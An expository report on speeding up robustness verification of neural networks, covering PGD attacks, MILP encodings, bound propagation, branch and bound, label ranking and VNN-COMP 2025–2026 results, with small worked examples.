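# Speeding up robustness verification of neural networks with adversarial attacks and learned solvers

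## What robustness verification asks and why it is slow

Robustness verification means proving that no small change to an input alters a neural network's answer, or finding one that does. The subject took shape after researchers discovered in 2013 that accurate image classifiers can mislabel a picture after a change too slight for a person to notice. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example, and it is a counterexample to the claim that the network is robust. Testing many altered inputs may turn up a counterexample, but it cannot prove that none exists, because there are infinitely many allowed inputs.

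A verifier has to decide whether a property holds for every input in the region. In an early application, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had only 300 hidden neurons, yet a single query could take hours.

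### The query, and the smallest perturbation

The networks in this report are classifiers built from layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(h) = max(0, h) to the result h. The neuron is active when h is positive, so it outputs h, and inactive when h is negative, so it outputs 0. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

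A robustness query is whether a network gives the correct label to every input within a distance ε of a given input. Distance is usually measured as L∞, the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image with ε = 2/255, each pixel value may move up or down by up to two of its 255 steps, and all pixels may change at once. The allowed inputs therefore form a box around the original.

*An RNN-Based Framework for the MILP Problem in Robustness Verification* (Xue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) states the query as a minimisation. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label, and the goal is to find the smallest margin over all allowed inputs and all rivals. The network is robust exactly when that minimum is above zero.

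A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to follow the methods by hand. The original input is (0, 0), and

h1 = x1 + x2 + 0.6

h2 = x1 − x2 − 0.6

margin = 1.1 − ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2).

At the centre h1 is 0.6 and h2 is −0.6, so the margin is 0.5 and the label is correct. With ε = 0.5 each input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. At the corner (0.5, 0.5) h1 rises to 1.6 while h2 stays at −0.6, and the margin falls to −0.5, so the network is not robust at this distance.

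A harder task is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In the example, the lowest margin within distance ε of the centre is 0.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.25. Knowing this threshold is enough to answer the yes-or-no question for every ε, but a single yes-or-no answer shows only which side of ε the threshold lies on. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard way to find the threshold from yes-or-no answers, which is to bisect by verifying at one distance, halving the remaining interval, and verifying again. Each halving requires a complete verification. Many methods that claim large speedups solve only one of these two problems, so it matters which one a measurement refers to.

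### What an attack can settle

The cheapest way to answer "not robust" is to find a counterexample, and the standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, give the update as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ).

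Here L is the classification loss for weights θ and correct label y, ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction in each coordinate. The projection Π moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest allowed point. For a box, this means clipping each coordinate. The attack starts at a random point in the region and repeats the update. With two labels, raising the usual classification loss is the same as lowering the margin.

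With α = 0.2, PGD starts at the centre of the example and steps first to (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is 0.1, and then to (0.4, 0.4), where it is −0.3. The negative margin refutes robustness at ε = 0.5, and anyone can check this by running the network once on that point. PGD is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. This counterexample lies at distance 0.4, while the nearest one lies at 0.25.

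A failed PGD attack does not prove that the network is robust. If the random start is (−0.45, −0.45), both hidden neurons are inactive, the margin is 1.1 everywhere around that point, and the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. Such starts fill 8 percent of the square, and a few restarts solve the problem in this small example. In a large network, no one knows in advance how many restarts would be enough. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose makers deliberately embedded counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. A tool that treated a failed attack as proof of robustness would give wrong answers on this benchmark.

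### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never calls a network robust when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "robust" or "not robust" correctly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of the verifier PyRAT as complete in this sense for ReLU networks, but a complete verifier may still run out of time on any given query.

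An attack on its own can only return "not robust" or no result. Methods that compute guaranteed but loose bounds, described below, are sound but incomplete, because they return "robust" when the bounds rule out a violation and no result otherwise. Some methods are unsound, such as SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition. It samples the network's outputs and reports "robust" when the estimated range contains no violation. Its own description calls these results high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may be wider than the sampled one.

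The competition's scoring reflects that a wrong answer is much worse for users than no answer. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one claiming a violation to prove it, because it can produce a counterexample for them to run, whereas a claim of robustness usually can't be checked so easily.

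A verifier can also give wrong results even if its method is proven sound, because verifiers contain bugs and compute with rounded numbers, while their proofs assume exact ones. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one, and the fourth-placed tool had 94.

### Why exact answers are expensive

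Complexity theory helps explain the long running times. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time given the right hint. Polynomial time means time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

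The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies others. The search for a counterexample to robustness has this form, so a "yes" answer means the network is not robust. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. The repairs show where the difficulty comes from.

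The 2017 proof of membership in NP used the counterexample itself as the hint. But a counterexample consists of real numbers, and no one had shown that these can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use one bit per ReLU, saying whether it is active or inactive. Once this pattern is known, each ReLU can be replaced by linear conditions. An active neuron must satisfy h ≥ 0 and passes on h; an inactive one must satisfy h ≤ 0 and passes on 0. The problem is then a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the right pattern, and networks with a bounded number of ReLUs can be verified in polynomial time however many inputs they have.

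For hardness, the proof translates a known NP-complete problem into a network. That problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. Each network input stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of neurons compute "not", "or" and "and". The obstacle is that a network input can take any value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange block the values in between with the expression

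z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The corresponding expression in the original proof let other values through. In follow-up work, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) contains a proof that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. Depth is therefore not what makes it hard. The competition has turned the construction to practical use: its SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas as networks, which gives the organisers a hundred queries whose answers they know beforehand.

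Approximating the smallest perturbation does not obviously help either. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. Their theorem covers the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, but not the L∞ distance that most verifiers use.

All of these results concern worst cases. A trained classifier is not built to encode a 3-SAT formula, and Katz and colleagues observed that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Verification can still be slow in practice, but how often varies widely between networks. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier of 2025 and 2026, on 60,000 queries against six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 2,994 queries, about 5 percent,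 even though the classifiers had been trained for certifiable robustness. The share was 14.33 percent on one network and 1.32 percent on another.

### One binary variable for each undecided neuron

The on-off pattern in Sälzer and Lange's proof leads directly to the exact method that much later work builds on, in which a verifier translates the query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A MILP is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The verifier can then pass the program to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. The tool MIPVerify, from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), works this way.

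The translation needs a guaranteed range [l, u] for the value h of every hidden neuron over the allowed region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and its output is y = h. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. Both kinds are stable, and neither needs anything beyond a linear equation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the translation adds a binary variable a with these constraints:

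y ≥ 0

y ≥ h

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ h − l · (1 − a)

a = 0 or a = 1.

When a = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ h. Together with the second line, this forces y = h, and the third line holds automatically because h never exceeds u. When a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0, and the fourth line holds automatically because h never falls below l. This is called a big-M encoding, after the letter M that textbooks use for a constant large enough to switch off a constraint. Here the constants are −l and u, and the solver performs better when they are smaller.

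In the example at ε = 0.5, h1 ranges over [−0.4, 1.6] and h2 over [−1.6, 0.4]. Both neurons are unstable, so each needs a binary variable. For h1, the last two inequalities are y1 ≤ 1.6 · a1 and y1 ≤ h1 + 0.4 · (1 − a1). Two binary variables allow four on-off patterns, but the pattern with h1 inactive and h2 active never occurs in the square, because x2 would have to be −0.6 or lower. With n unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz and colleagues noted that splitting a problem into all of its cases is practical only for very small networks.

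### Where the ranges come from

Bound propagation finds l and u layer by layer, starting from the range of the input. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, finds the largest value of a weighted sum by taking the upper end of each variable's range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. It does the reverse for the smallest value, then applies ReLU to both. The ranges for h1 and h2 above were calculated this way and are exact, because the two neurons depend directly on the inputs.

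Interval arithmetic loses precision at the next layer. ReLU(h1) lies in [0, 1.6] and ReLU(h2) in [0, 0.4], so it puts the margin in [−0.5, 1.5]. The lower end is exact, but the true maximum is 1.1. A margin of 1.5 would require h1 to be at most 0 while h2 is 0.4, which is the on-off pattern that cannot occur. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

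Symbolic propagation reduces this loss by carrying formulas in the input variables through the network and inserting numbers only at the end. Suppose one neuron computes x + y and another computes y, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the difference between the two neurons' outputs, but the formula for that difference simplifies to x, which has the range [0, 1]. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, the symbolic range of an output is [−3, 1], while the naive calculation gives [−7, 5].

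An unstable neuron interrupts the formula, because max(0, h) is not linear. Weng and colleagues handle this in their algorithm Fast-Lin by enclosing ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u/(u − l) · (h − l).

The formulas stay linear, and the computation is little more than a series of matrix multiplications. On small networks, Fast-Lin certified a radius a half to a third of the exact one found by Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. The certified radius is sound, but the algorithm cannot determine whether the network is robust between that radius and the true one.

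Tighter ranges help in a MILP in two ways. They can show that a neuron is stable, which removes its binary variable, and they shrink the constants for neurons that stay unstable.

### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation is a looser and easier problem whose feasible set contains that of the original. The obvious one here lets the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1. The third and fourth constraints then confine a to an interval, and such an a exists exactly when

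y ≤ u · (h − l) / (u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ h, this describes a triangle in the plane of h and y. Its two lower sides are the graph of ReLU, and its upper side is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Xue and colleagues call this the "planet relaxation", after Planet, an early verifier. Without whole-number conditions, the query becomes a linear program.

If l = −1 and u = 3, the upper side is y ≤ 0.75 · (h + 1). At h = 0 a real neuron outputs 0, while the relaxed one may output anything up to 0.75. The gap is widest at this point, where it equals −l · u / (u − l). With l = −0.5 it would be about 0.43, which is another reason to want tight ranges. The relaxation introduces such a gap at every unstable neuron, and the gaps can add up in later layers.

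Every real behaviour of the network is feasible in the relaxed problem, so the relaxed minimum is never greater than the true minimum margin. A positive relaxed minimum therefore proves that the network is robust. If the relaxed minimum is negative, either a counterexample exists or the relaxation was too loose.

The 2026 competition gives some idea of how many properties loose bounds can prove by themselves. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then bound propagation, with no exact search. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a GPU, but most of the difference comes from queries that need a method beyond relaxation, better hardware, or both.

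### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the query into cases until the bounds are tight enough. For a ReLU network, it works as follows.

1. Put the whole query on a list of open subproblems.
2. Take one subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin with a relaxation.
3. If the bound is positive, or if no input satisfies the subproblem's constraints, discard the subproblem. It contains no counterexample.
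4. Otherwise run the real network at the input where the relaxed problem has its minimum. If the margin there is zero or negative, stop and answer "not robust".
5. If the margin is positive, choose a neuron that is still unstable and make two subproblems. One adds h ≤ 0 and y = 0, the other h ≥ 0 and y = h. Put both on the list and return to step 2.
6. When the list is empty, answer "robust".

The procedure ends because each split removes one unstable neuron, and the relaxation is exact once none are left. A MILP solver does much the same when it fixes a binary variable to 0 and then to 1. Specialised verifiers often replace the linear program in step 2 with faster bound propagation on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 do this.

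On the running example at ε = 0.5, the search ends immediately. The relaxed minimum is −0.5, at (0.5, 0.5), and the real network has the same margin there, so this point is a counterexample. A variant has the same hidden neurons and square, but its margin is 1.7 − ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2). The true minimum is 0.1, so this network is robust. The relaxed minimum is −0.1, because at (0.5, 0.5) the relaxation allows the second neuron to output 0.2 although h2 is −0.6. The search therefore has to split on one of the two neurons.

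| First split | Subproblem | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | h2 ≤ 0 | 0.1 |
| h2 | h2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 |
| h1 | h1 ≤ 0 | 1.42 |
| h1 | h1 ≥ 0 | −0.1 |
| h1, then h2 | h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0 | 0.1 |
| h1, then h2 | h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 | 0.7 |

Splitting h2 first settles the query after three bound computations, counting the one for the whole square. Splitting h1 first takes five, because the half with h1 ≥ 0 keeps the loose triangle for h2 that prevented the first bound from settling the query. Both orders give the same answer, and with two neurons the extra computations matter little, but in a deep search each poor choice can double the work that remains below it.

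Methods for speeding up exact verification can therefore target three things. The first is the number of unstable neurons, which sets the worst case because each one can double the number of patterns. Zhu and colleagues built Agrify to lower this number using the distance found by an attack. The second is the order of splitting, which determines how many of those patterns the search visits. Researchers have tried both hand-made scores and trained models for choosing the next neuron to split. The third is the order of subproblems, which matters when a counterexample exists. In the running example, every counterexample has h1 active and h2 inactive, so searching the half with h1 ≤ 0 cannot find one. On a robust network, the search must settle every subproblem anyway, so reordering them saves no work if the splits stay the same.

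## Running an attack first and proving only what survives it

PGD can often find a counterexample in seconds where an exact search would take minutes. The simplest way to use this is to run the attack before the verifier:

1. Run PGD from several random starts inside the allowed region.
2. If a run reaches a point with a margin of zero or below, run the network on that point. If the violation is real, answer "not robust" and stop.
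3. If no start produces a confirmed counterexample, pass the whole query to the verifier and return its answer.

Running an attack first changes only the running time, so the pipeline is as sound and complete as the verifier inside it. It returns "not robust" early only when the attack has found a confirmed counterexample. If the attack fails, the verifier still has to prove everything it would have had to prove without the attack.

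Several competition tools work this way. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, tries a fixed number of sample inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues reproduce nearly the same description of it for 2025 and 2026.

### When the attack pays for itself

Let p be the share of queries that are not robust, s the share of those on which the attack succeeds, t_a the time the attack takes and t_v the time the verifier takes. Suppose for now that t_v is the same for every query. The attack always runs. The verifier runs too, unless the query is non-robust and the attack succeeds, which happens with probability p·s. The expected time per query is therefore

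t_a + (1 − p·s) · t_v.

With t_a = 2 s, p = 0.3, s = 0.9 and t_v = 200 s, the verifier runs on 73 percent of the queries. The average time per query is 2 + 146 = 148 s, against 200 s without the attack. The attack saves time whenever t_a is below p·s·t_v, which is 54 s here, so it could use many more restarts and still save time. Even an instant attack that never missed would leave an average of 140 s, because 70 percent of the queries are robust and need a proof.

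In this example, a failed attack lowers the chance that the query is non-robust from 30 percent to about 4 percent, which helps in deciding whether to continue the attack. A second round of restarts that caught half of the remaining counterexamples would take 2 s and save about 4 s of verification per query.

Verifiers rarely take equally long on robust and non-robust queries. If they take t_r on robust ones and t_n on non-robust ones, the expected time becomes

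t_a + p · (1 − s) · t_n + (1 − p) · t_r,

and the saving is p·s·t_n − t_a. The time for robust queries drops out of the saving altogether. With t_r fixed at 200 s and the other values as before:

| Verifier's time on a non-robust query | Average without attack | Average with attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 146 s | 142.6 s |
| 200 s | 200 s | 148 s |
| 1,000 s | 440 s | 172 s |

Below about 7.4 s, the attack takes more time than it saves. The calculation also assumes that the verifier would have taken as long to find the counterexamples PGD finds as the ones it misses. If PGD mostly finds those that the verifier would also have found quickly, the saving is smaller.

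The same verifier can find some counterexamples quickly and others slowly. The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues examined in 2017. Six of its first 55 queries in the 2026 competition have counterexamples. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, found three of these in under 0.6 s, needed about 17 s for two more and gave no answer on the last. It proved the property in each of the other 49 queries, taking 11 to 14 s on all but one, which took 31 s.

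### Trying the likeliest rival label first

A robustness query about a classifier with ten labels contains nine smaller queries, one for each rival label. A counterexample for any one rival settles the query, but a proof of robustness has to cover all nine. If exactly one rival can win and each check takes equally long, finding the counterexample takes five checks on average when the rivals are checked in random order, and one check when that rival is checked first.

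*Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses symbolic propagation to decide which rival labels to check and in what order. The propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every label's score over the whole input region. The method skips any rival whose upper bound is below the correct label's lower bound, because no allowed input can make that rival win. An existing verifier then checks the remaining rivals one at a time, starting with the highest upper bound, and stops at the first counterexample.

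Much the same group developed the idea further as "eager falsification". Guo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define the affinity between a rival label and the correct one as

affinity = u − l if u ≥ l, and −∞ otherwise,

where u is the upper bound on the rival's score and l is the lower bound on the correct label's score. Since l is the same for every rival, this produces the same order as the upper bounds alone. The main additions in 2021 are convolutional networks, a fourth verifier and larger experiments.

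In the worked example, the correct label scores between 1 and 14, and the three rivals have upper bounds of 24, 0 and 8. Their affinities are 23, −∞ and 7, so the verifier tries the rival with 24, then the one with 8, and skips the one with 0. Affinity is a crude measure because it compares a rival's upper bound with the correct label's lower bound, even if no single input produces both scores. Subtracting the symbolic formulas before inserting numbers shows that the rival with affinity 7 can lead the correct label by at most 2.

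Ranking the rivals by their scores on the original input would take less computation, but that ranking does not depend on ε. Guo and colleagues show an image of a 7 that their network considers 15 percent likely to be a 3 and 6 percent likely to be a 9. The ranges also put 3 first at ε = 5, apparently measured in pixel steps out of 255, but they put 9 first at ε = 7. At ε = 3 no rival is left on the list, so the ranking step has already proved the network robust for this image.

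To test the ranking, they counted how often the label at each position in the list had a counterexample. In most cases, this frequency fell steadily from the top of the list to the bottom. On one network at ε = 3, the fourth label had counterexamples more often than the first, which they attribute to loose bounds.

The speed-ups depend heavily on ε. Wan and colleagues measured the total time for 100 images of handwritten digits with the exact verifier MIPVerify. The times with ranking include the ranking itself:

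| Hidden neurons | ε | MIPVerify alone | With ranked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 84.2 s | 2.3 s |
| 48 | 3 | 275.5 s | 71.0 s |
| 48 | 5 | 526.8 s | 348.5 s |
| 48 | 11 | 1,217.5 s | 1,211.3 s |
| 200 | 1 | 1,033.9 s | 61.6 s |
| 200 | 5 | 8,301.9 s | 7,637.0 s |
| 500 | 1 | 3,802.8 s | 2,743.4 s |

The largest speedup was 36 times, on the smallest network at the smallest distance. On the same network at ε = 11, there was almost no speedup. Two other verifiers, DeepZ and Neurify, became slower in some settings. For example, Neurify's time rose from 122 s to 152 s on the network with 500 hidden neurons at ε = 7. Wan and colleagues suspect that checking each rival class separately repeats work that a joint check would do once.

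Guo and colleagues report a much larger speed-up, 218 times, using DeepZ, which is sound but incomplete, on a convolutional network with 5,704 ReLUs at ε = 5. The time for 100 images fell from 2,362 s to under 11 s, nearly all of it spent on ranking and only 0.22 s on DeepZ. All 100 images were robust, so the speed-up did not come from finding counterexamples early. The bound propagation used for ranking had evidently proved the images robust on its own.

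The Neurify results show more clearly what the order alone contributes, because Neurify already discards impossible rivals. The best speedup there was 4.55, measured as the time saved divided by the new time. The order cannot help on robust networks, because every remaining rival needs a proof. It also matters little at large distances, because so many rivals have counterexamples that almost any order finds one soon.

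Changing the order in which rivals are checked does not affect the guarantee, and dropping a rival is safe as long as the bounds are sound. The same ranking can also guide an attack, with PGD lowering the margin to the top-ranked rival before trying the others. Eager falsification is still in use, and the developers of ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, list it among the methods behind its search.

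### Attacking properties other than robustness

PGD lowers the margin between two scores, but many properties worth checking do not compare scores. An engineer may require that a controller's output stay strictly between 2 and 5, or that it always exceed one of the inputs. David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matt Dwyer built DNNF so that ordinary attacks can test such properties. According to their description in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), DNNF only looks for counterexamples and never proves a property.

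The conversion, set out in *DNNV* (2021), has four steps:

1. Negate the property, which gives a description of every violation.
2. Write this description as a list of alternatives, each consisting of linear inequalities that must all hold together.
3. For each alternative, append a few neurons to the network so that the extended network has two outputs, and the first is at most as large as the second exactly when all the inequalities hold.
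4. Attack each extended network as if it were a classifier with two labels.

For the controller, the alternatives are y ≤ 2 and y ≥ 5. One extended network outputs y and 2, and the other outputs 5 and y. In both, a violation means the first output is less than or equal to the second.

An alternative with several inequalities needs a little more. In the SAT ReLU benchmark, the one that encodes logical formulas, an input satisfies the formula when y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. A suitable pair of outputs is

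ReLU(1 − y1) + ReLU(y2) and 0.

The sum is never negative and is zero only when both inequalities hold, so PGD can search for a satisfying input by lowering it.

*DNNV* contains a proof that the original property holds exactly when the first output stays above the second in every extended network produced by the conversion. An attack that succeeds on any of these networks therefore finds a counterexample to the original property. If a property mentions the inputs, they must also be available at the end of the network. LinearizeNN, a benchmark built on a controller for taxiing aircraft, does this with a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer.

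Researchers have since applied this to systems that are not neural networks. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes training a network on data from a physical system, then using DNNF to run attacks that test whether the system can reach a given state. The attacks include PGD and three other standard gradient methods. A counterexample refutes a claim about the trained network only, so an engineer still has to test it on the physical system.

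The same logic applies to rules in which a set of concepts implies a label, such as "an image with a red octagon gets the label stop sign". *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) studies these rules. A counterexample must contain every concept in the set and still receive a different label. Each concept corresponds to one side of a plane in a hidden layer, so requiring a concept can rule out much of the search space halfway through the network.

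Shriver returned to the competition in 2026 with Agate, which puts all the alternatives into a single extended network. Agate runs its attack and its proof search in parallel, so a quick proof doesn't have to wait for the attack. A late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, the organisers accepted none of them, and Agate came last. This is a good reason to run the network on every counterexample before reporting it.

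### SuperSimple, a baseline with no search

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple for the 2026 competition partly to find out how much an attack and a few quick-to-compute bounds can settle on their own. After PGD, it tries two forms of bound propagation, CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the query.

CROWN works like Fast-Lin, except that the two lines around an unstable ReLU need not be parallel. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1 and still lie below ReLU. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes with gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as it can. Every choice of slopes in this range gives a sound bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time.

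SuperSimple came 9th of 13 tools with 665.3 points, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344.0. It still settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, or 46 percent, with 1,007 counterexamples and the rest proofs. The organisers give each benchmark equal weight, so its many answers on one very large benchmark did little to raise its rank.

The table covers the 16 of the 24 benchmarks in which SuperSimple settled at least one instance. SuperSimple's count is before the slash and α,β-CROWN's is after it.

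| Benchmark | Queries | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 126 / 127 | 21 / 25 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 200 | 35 / 38 | 0 / 139 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 100 | 34 / 50 | 31 / 50 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 200 | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
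| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 150 | 29 / 29 | 120 / 121 |
| ReluSplitter (older queries made harder) | 120 | 24 / 24 | 28 / 96 |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classifiers) | 60 | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 |
| Dist Shift (sheared digits) | 72 | 8 / 8 | 53 / 64 |
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 12 | 6 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 59 |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 60 | 0 / 45 | 11 / 14 |
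| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 0 / 6 | 17 / 62 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 0 / 0 | 26 / 194 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 66 |

SuperSimple found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. On eight benchmarks, the two found the same number of counterexamples. Two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples came from the safeNLP benchmark, and without that benchmark it found only 66 percent as many as the winner.

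These counts also give rough values for p and s in the formula, if we count a query as non-robust only when the winner found a counterexample. On safeNLP, about 61 percent of the queries are non-robust and PGD found a counterexample for every one, so running it first avoids most of the verifier runs. On ACAS Xu, p is about 0.25 and s about 0.81. On NN4Sys, no tool found a counterexample, so time spent on an attack is wasted. SoundnessBench has many counterexamples, but SuperSimple's PGD found none.

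Some of SuperSimple's answers were wrong. On SAT ReLU, the organisers penalised it 14 times for either wrong results or missing counterexamples. But it settled 149 of the 150 MalBeWare queries. Kaulen intended the tool to expose benchmarks like MalBeWare, which have become too easy to separate good verifiers from simple ones.

### Benchmarks that leave out what an attack can find

Competition results understate how much time an attack saves in ordinary use, because several benchmark makers ran an attack before choosing the queries. For the ViT benchmark, which has two small vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each candidate image. They discarded every image for which PGD found a counterexample and every image that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust. They kept 100 of the remaining images per network. In 2026, no tool found a counterexample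 on the ViT benchmark, and SuperSimple settled none of the benchmark's queries.

With the values used earlier, 300 of 1,000 queries are non-robust, and the attack finds 270 of them. If a benchmark maker runs this attack and discards those queries, 730 remain, of which 30 are non-robust. Repeating the same attack on the remaining queries finds nothing, so the pipeline takes 202 s per query, compared with 200 s for the verifier alone. On the full set, the same attack saved a quarter of the time.

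For CIFAR-100, the team removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust but kept some with known counterexamples, about 18 percent of the set, to catch unsound verifiers. They filtered TinyImageNet similarly. SuperSimple's results match this closely. It found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet, and no proofs on either. In ml4acopf, the perturbation size and violation threshold were set so that a simple PGD attack would fail. SuperSimple found no counterexamples there, while the winner found six.

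Researchers have good reason to filter out queries that PGD settles in a second, because these barely test how well a tool can prove robustness. But this also removes the counterexamples that could expose false proofs, as the α,β-CROWN team acknowledges for the ViT set. In 2026, ACT reported all 200 ViT queries robust, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Without a counterexample, nobody could show that any of ACT's additional answers was wrong.

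## Using the distance found by an attack to shrink the mixed-integer problem

A counterexample answers a robustness query, but it may not be the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If PGD changes the label at distance 0.3, the smallest perturbation is at most 0.3 and may be much less. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that attacks give upper bounds on this smallest distance without proving them tight, while verifiers give lower bounds. Agrify, which Zhu and colleagues presented in July 2021, uses the attack's upper bound to make the exact search smaller.

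### From an attack distance to a smaller program

Agrify takes a network, an input x and a distance ε. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues has these steps:

1. Run PGD on x and record the distance ε̂ between x and the counterexample it finds.
2. Compute a range for every hidden neuron by symbolic propagation, starting from the ε̂-ball, which contains all inputs within ε̂ of x.
3. Build the MILP from the network, x, ε and these ranges. Only neurons whose range crosses zero get a binary variable.
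4. Add the constraint that a chosen rival label scores higher than the correct one.
5. Make the size of the perturbation the quantity to minimise.
6. Run Gurobi. If the program is infeasible, return "robust". Otherwise return the input that Gurobi found.

Agrify uses only the counterexample's distance from the original input. In Zhu and colleagues' example with three inputs, the original input is (−2, 0, 3), and PGD finds a counterexample at (−1, 0, 2.5). The largest change to any input is 1, so ε̂ = 1. Within that distance, one hidden neuron is always inactive, another is always active, and the third has a pre-activation that ranges over [−1, 3]. The MILP therefore needs one binary variable instead of three.

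In the running example, the original input is (0, 0), with h1 = x1 + x2 + 0.6, h2 = x1 − x2 − 0.6 and margin 1.1 − ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2). With a step size of 0.1, PGD moves from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3), where the margin is −0.1, so ε̂ = 0.3.

| Distance used for the ranges | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | Binary variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [−0.4, 1.6] | [−1.6, 0.4] | 2 |
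| 0.4 | [−0.2, 1.4] | [−1.4, 0.2] | 2 |
| 0.3 | [0, 1.2] | [−1.2, 0] | 0 |

At 0.3 the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive. The margin simplifies to 0.5 − x1 − x2, and a linear program remains:

minimise t

subject to −t ≤ x1 ≤ t, −t ≤ x2 ≤ t, t ≤ 0.3 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5.

Since x1 + x2 is at most 2t, t must be at least 0.25, and the point (0.25, 0.25) reaches this value. The linear program finds the true smallest perturbation without branching.

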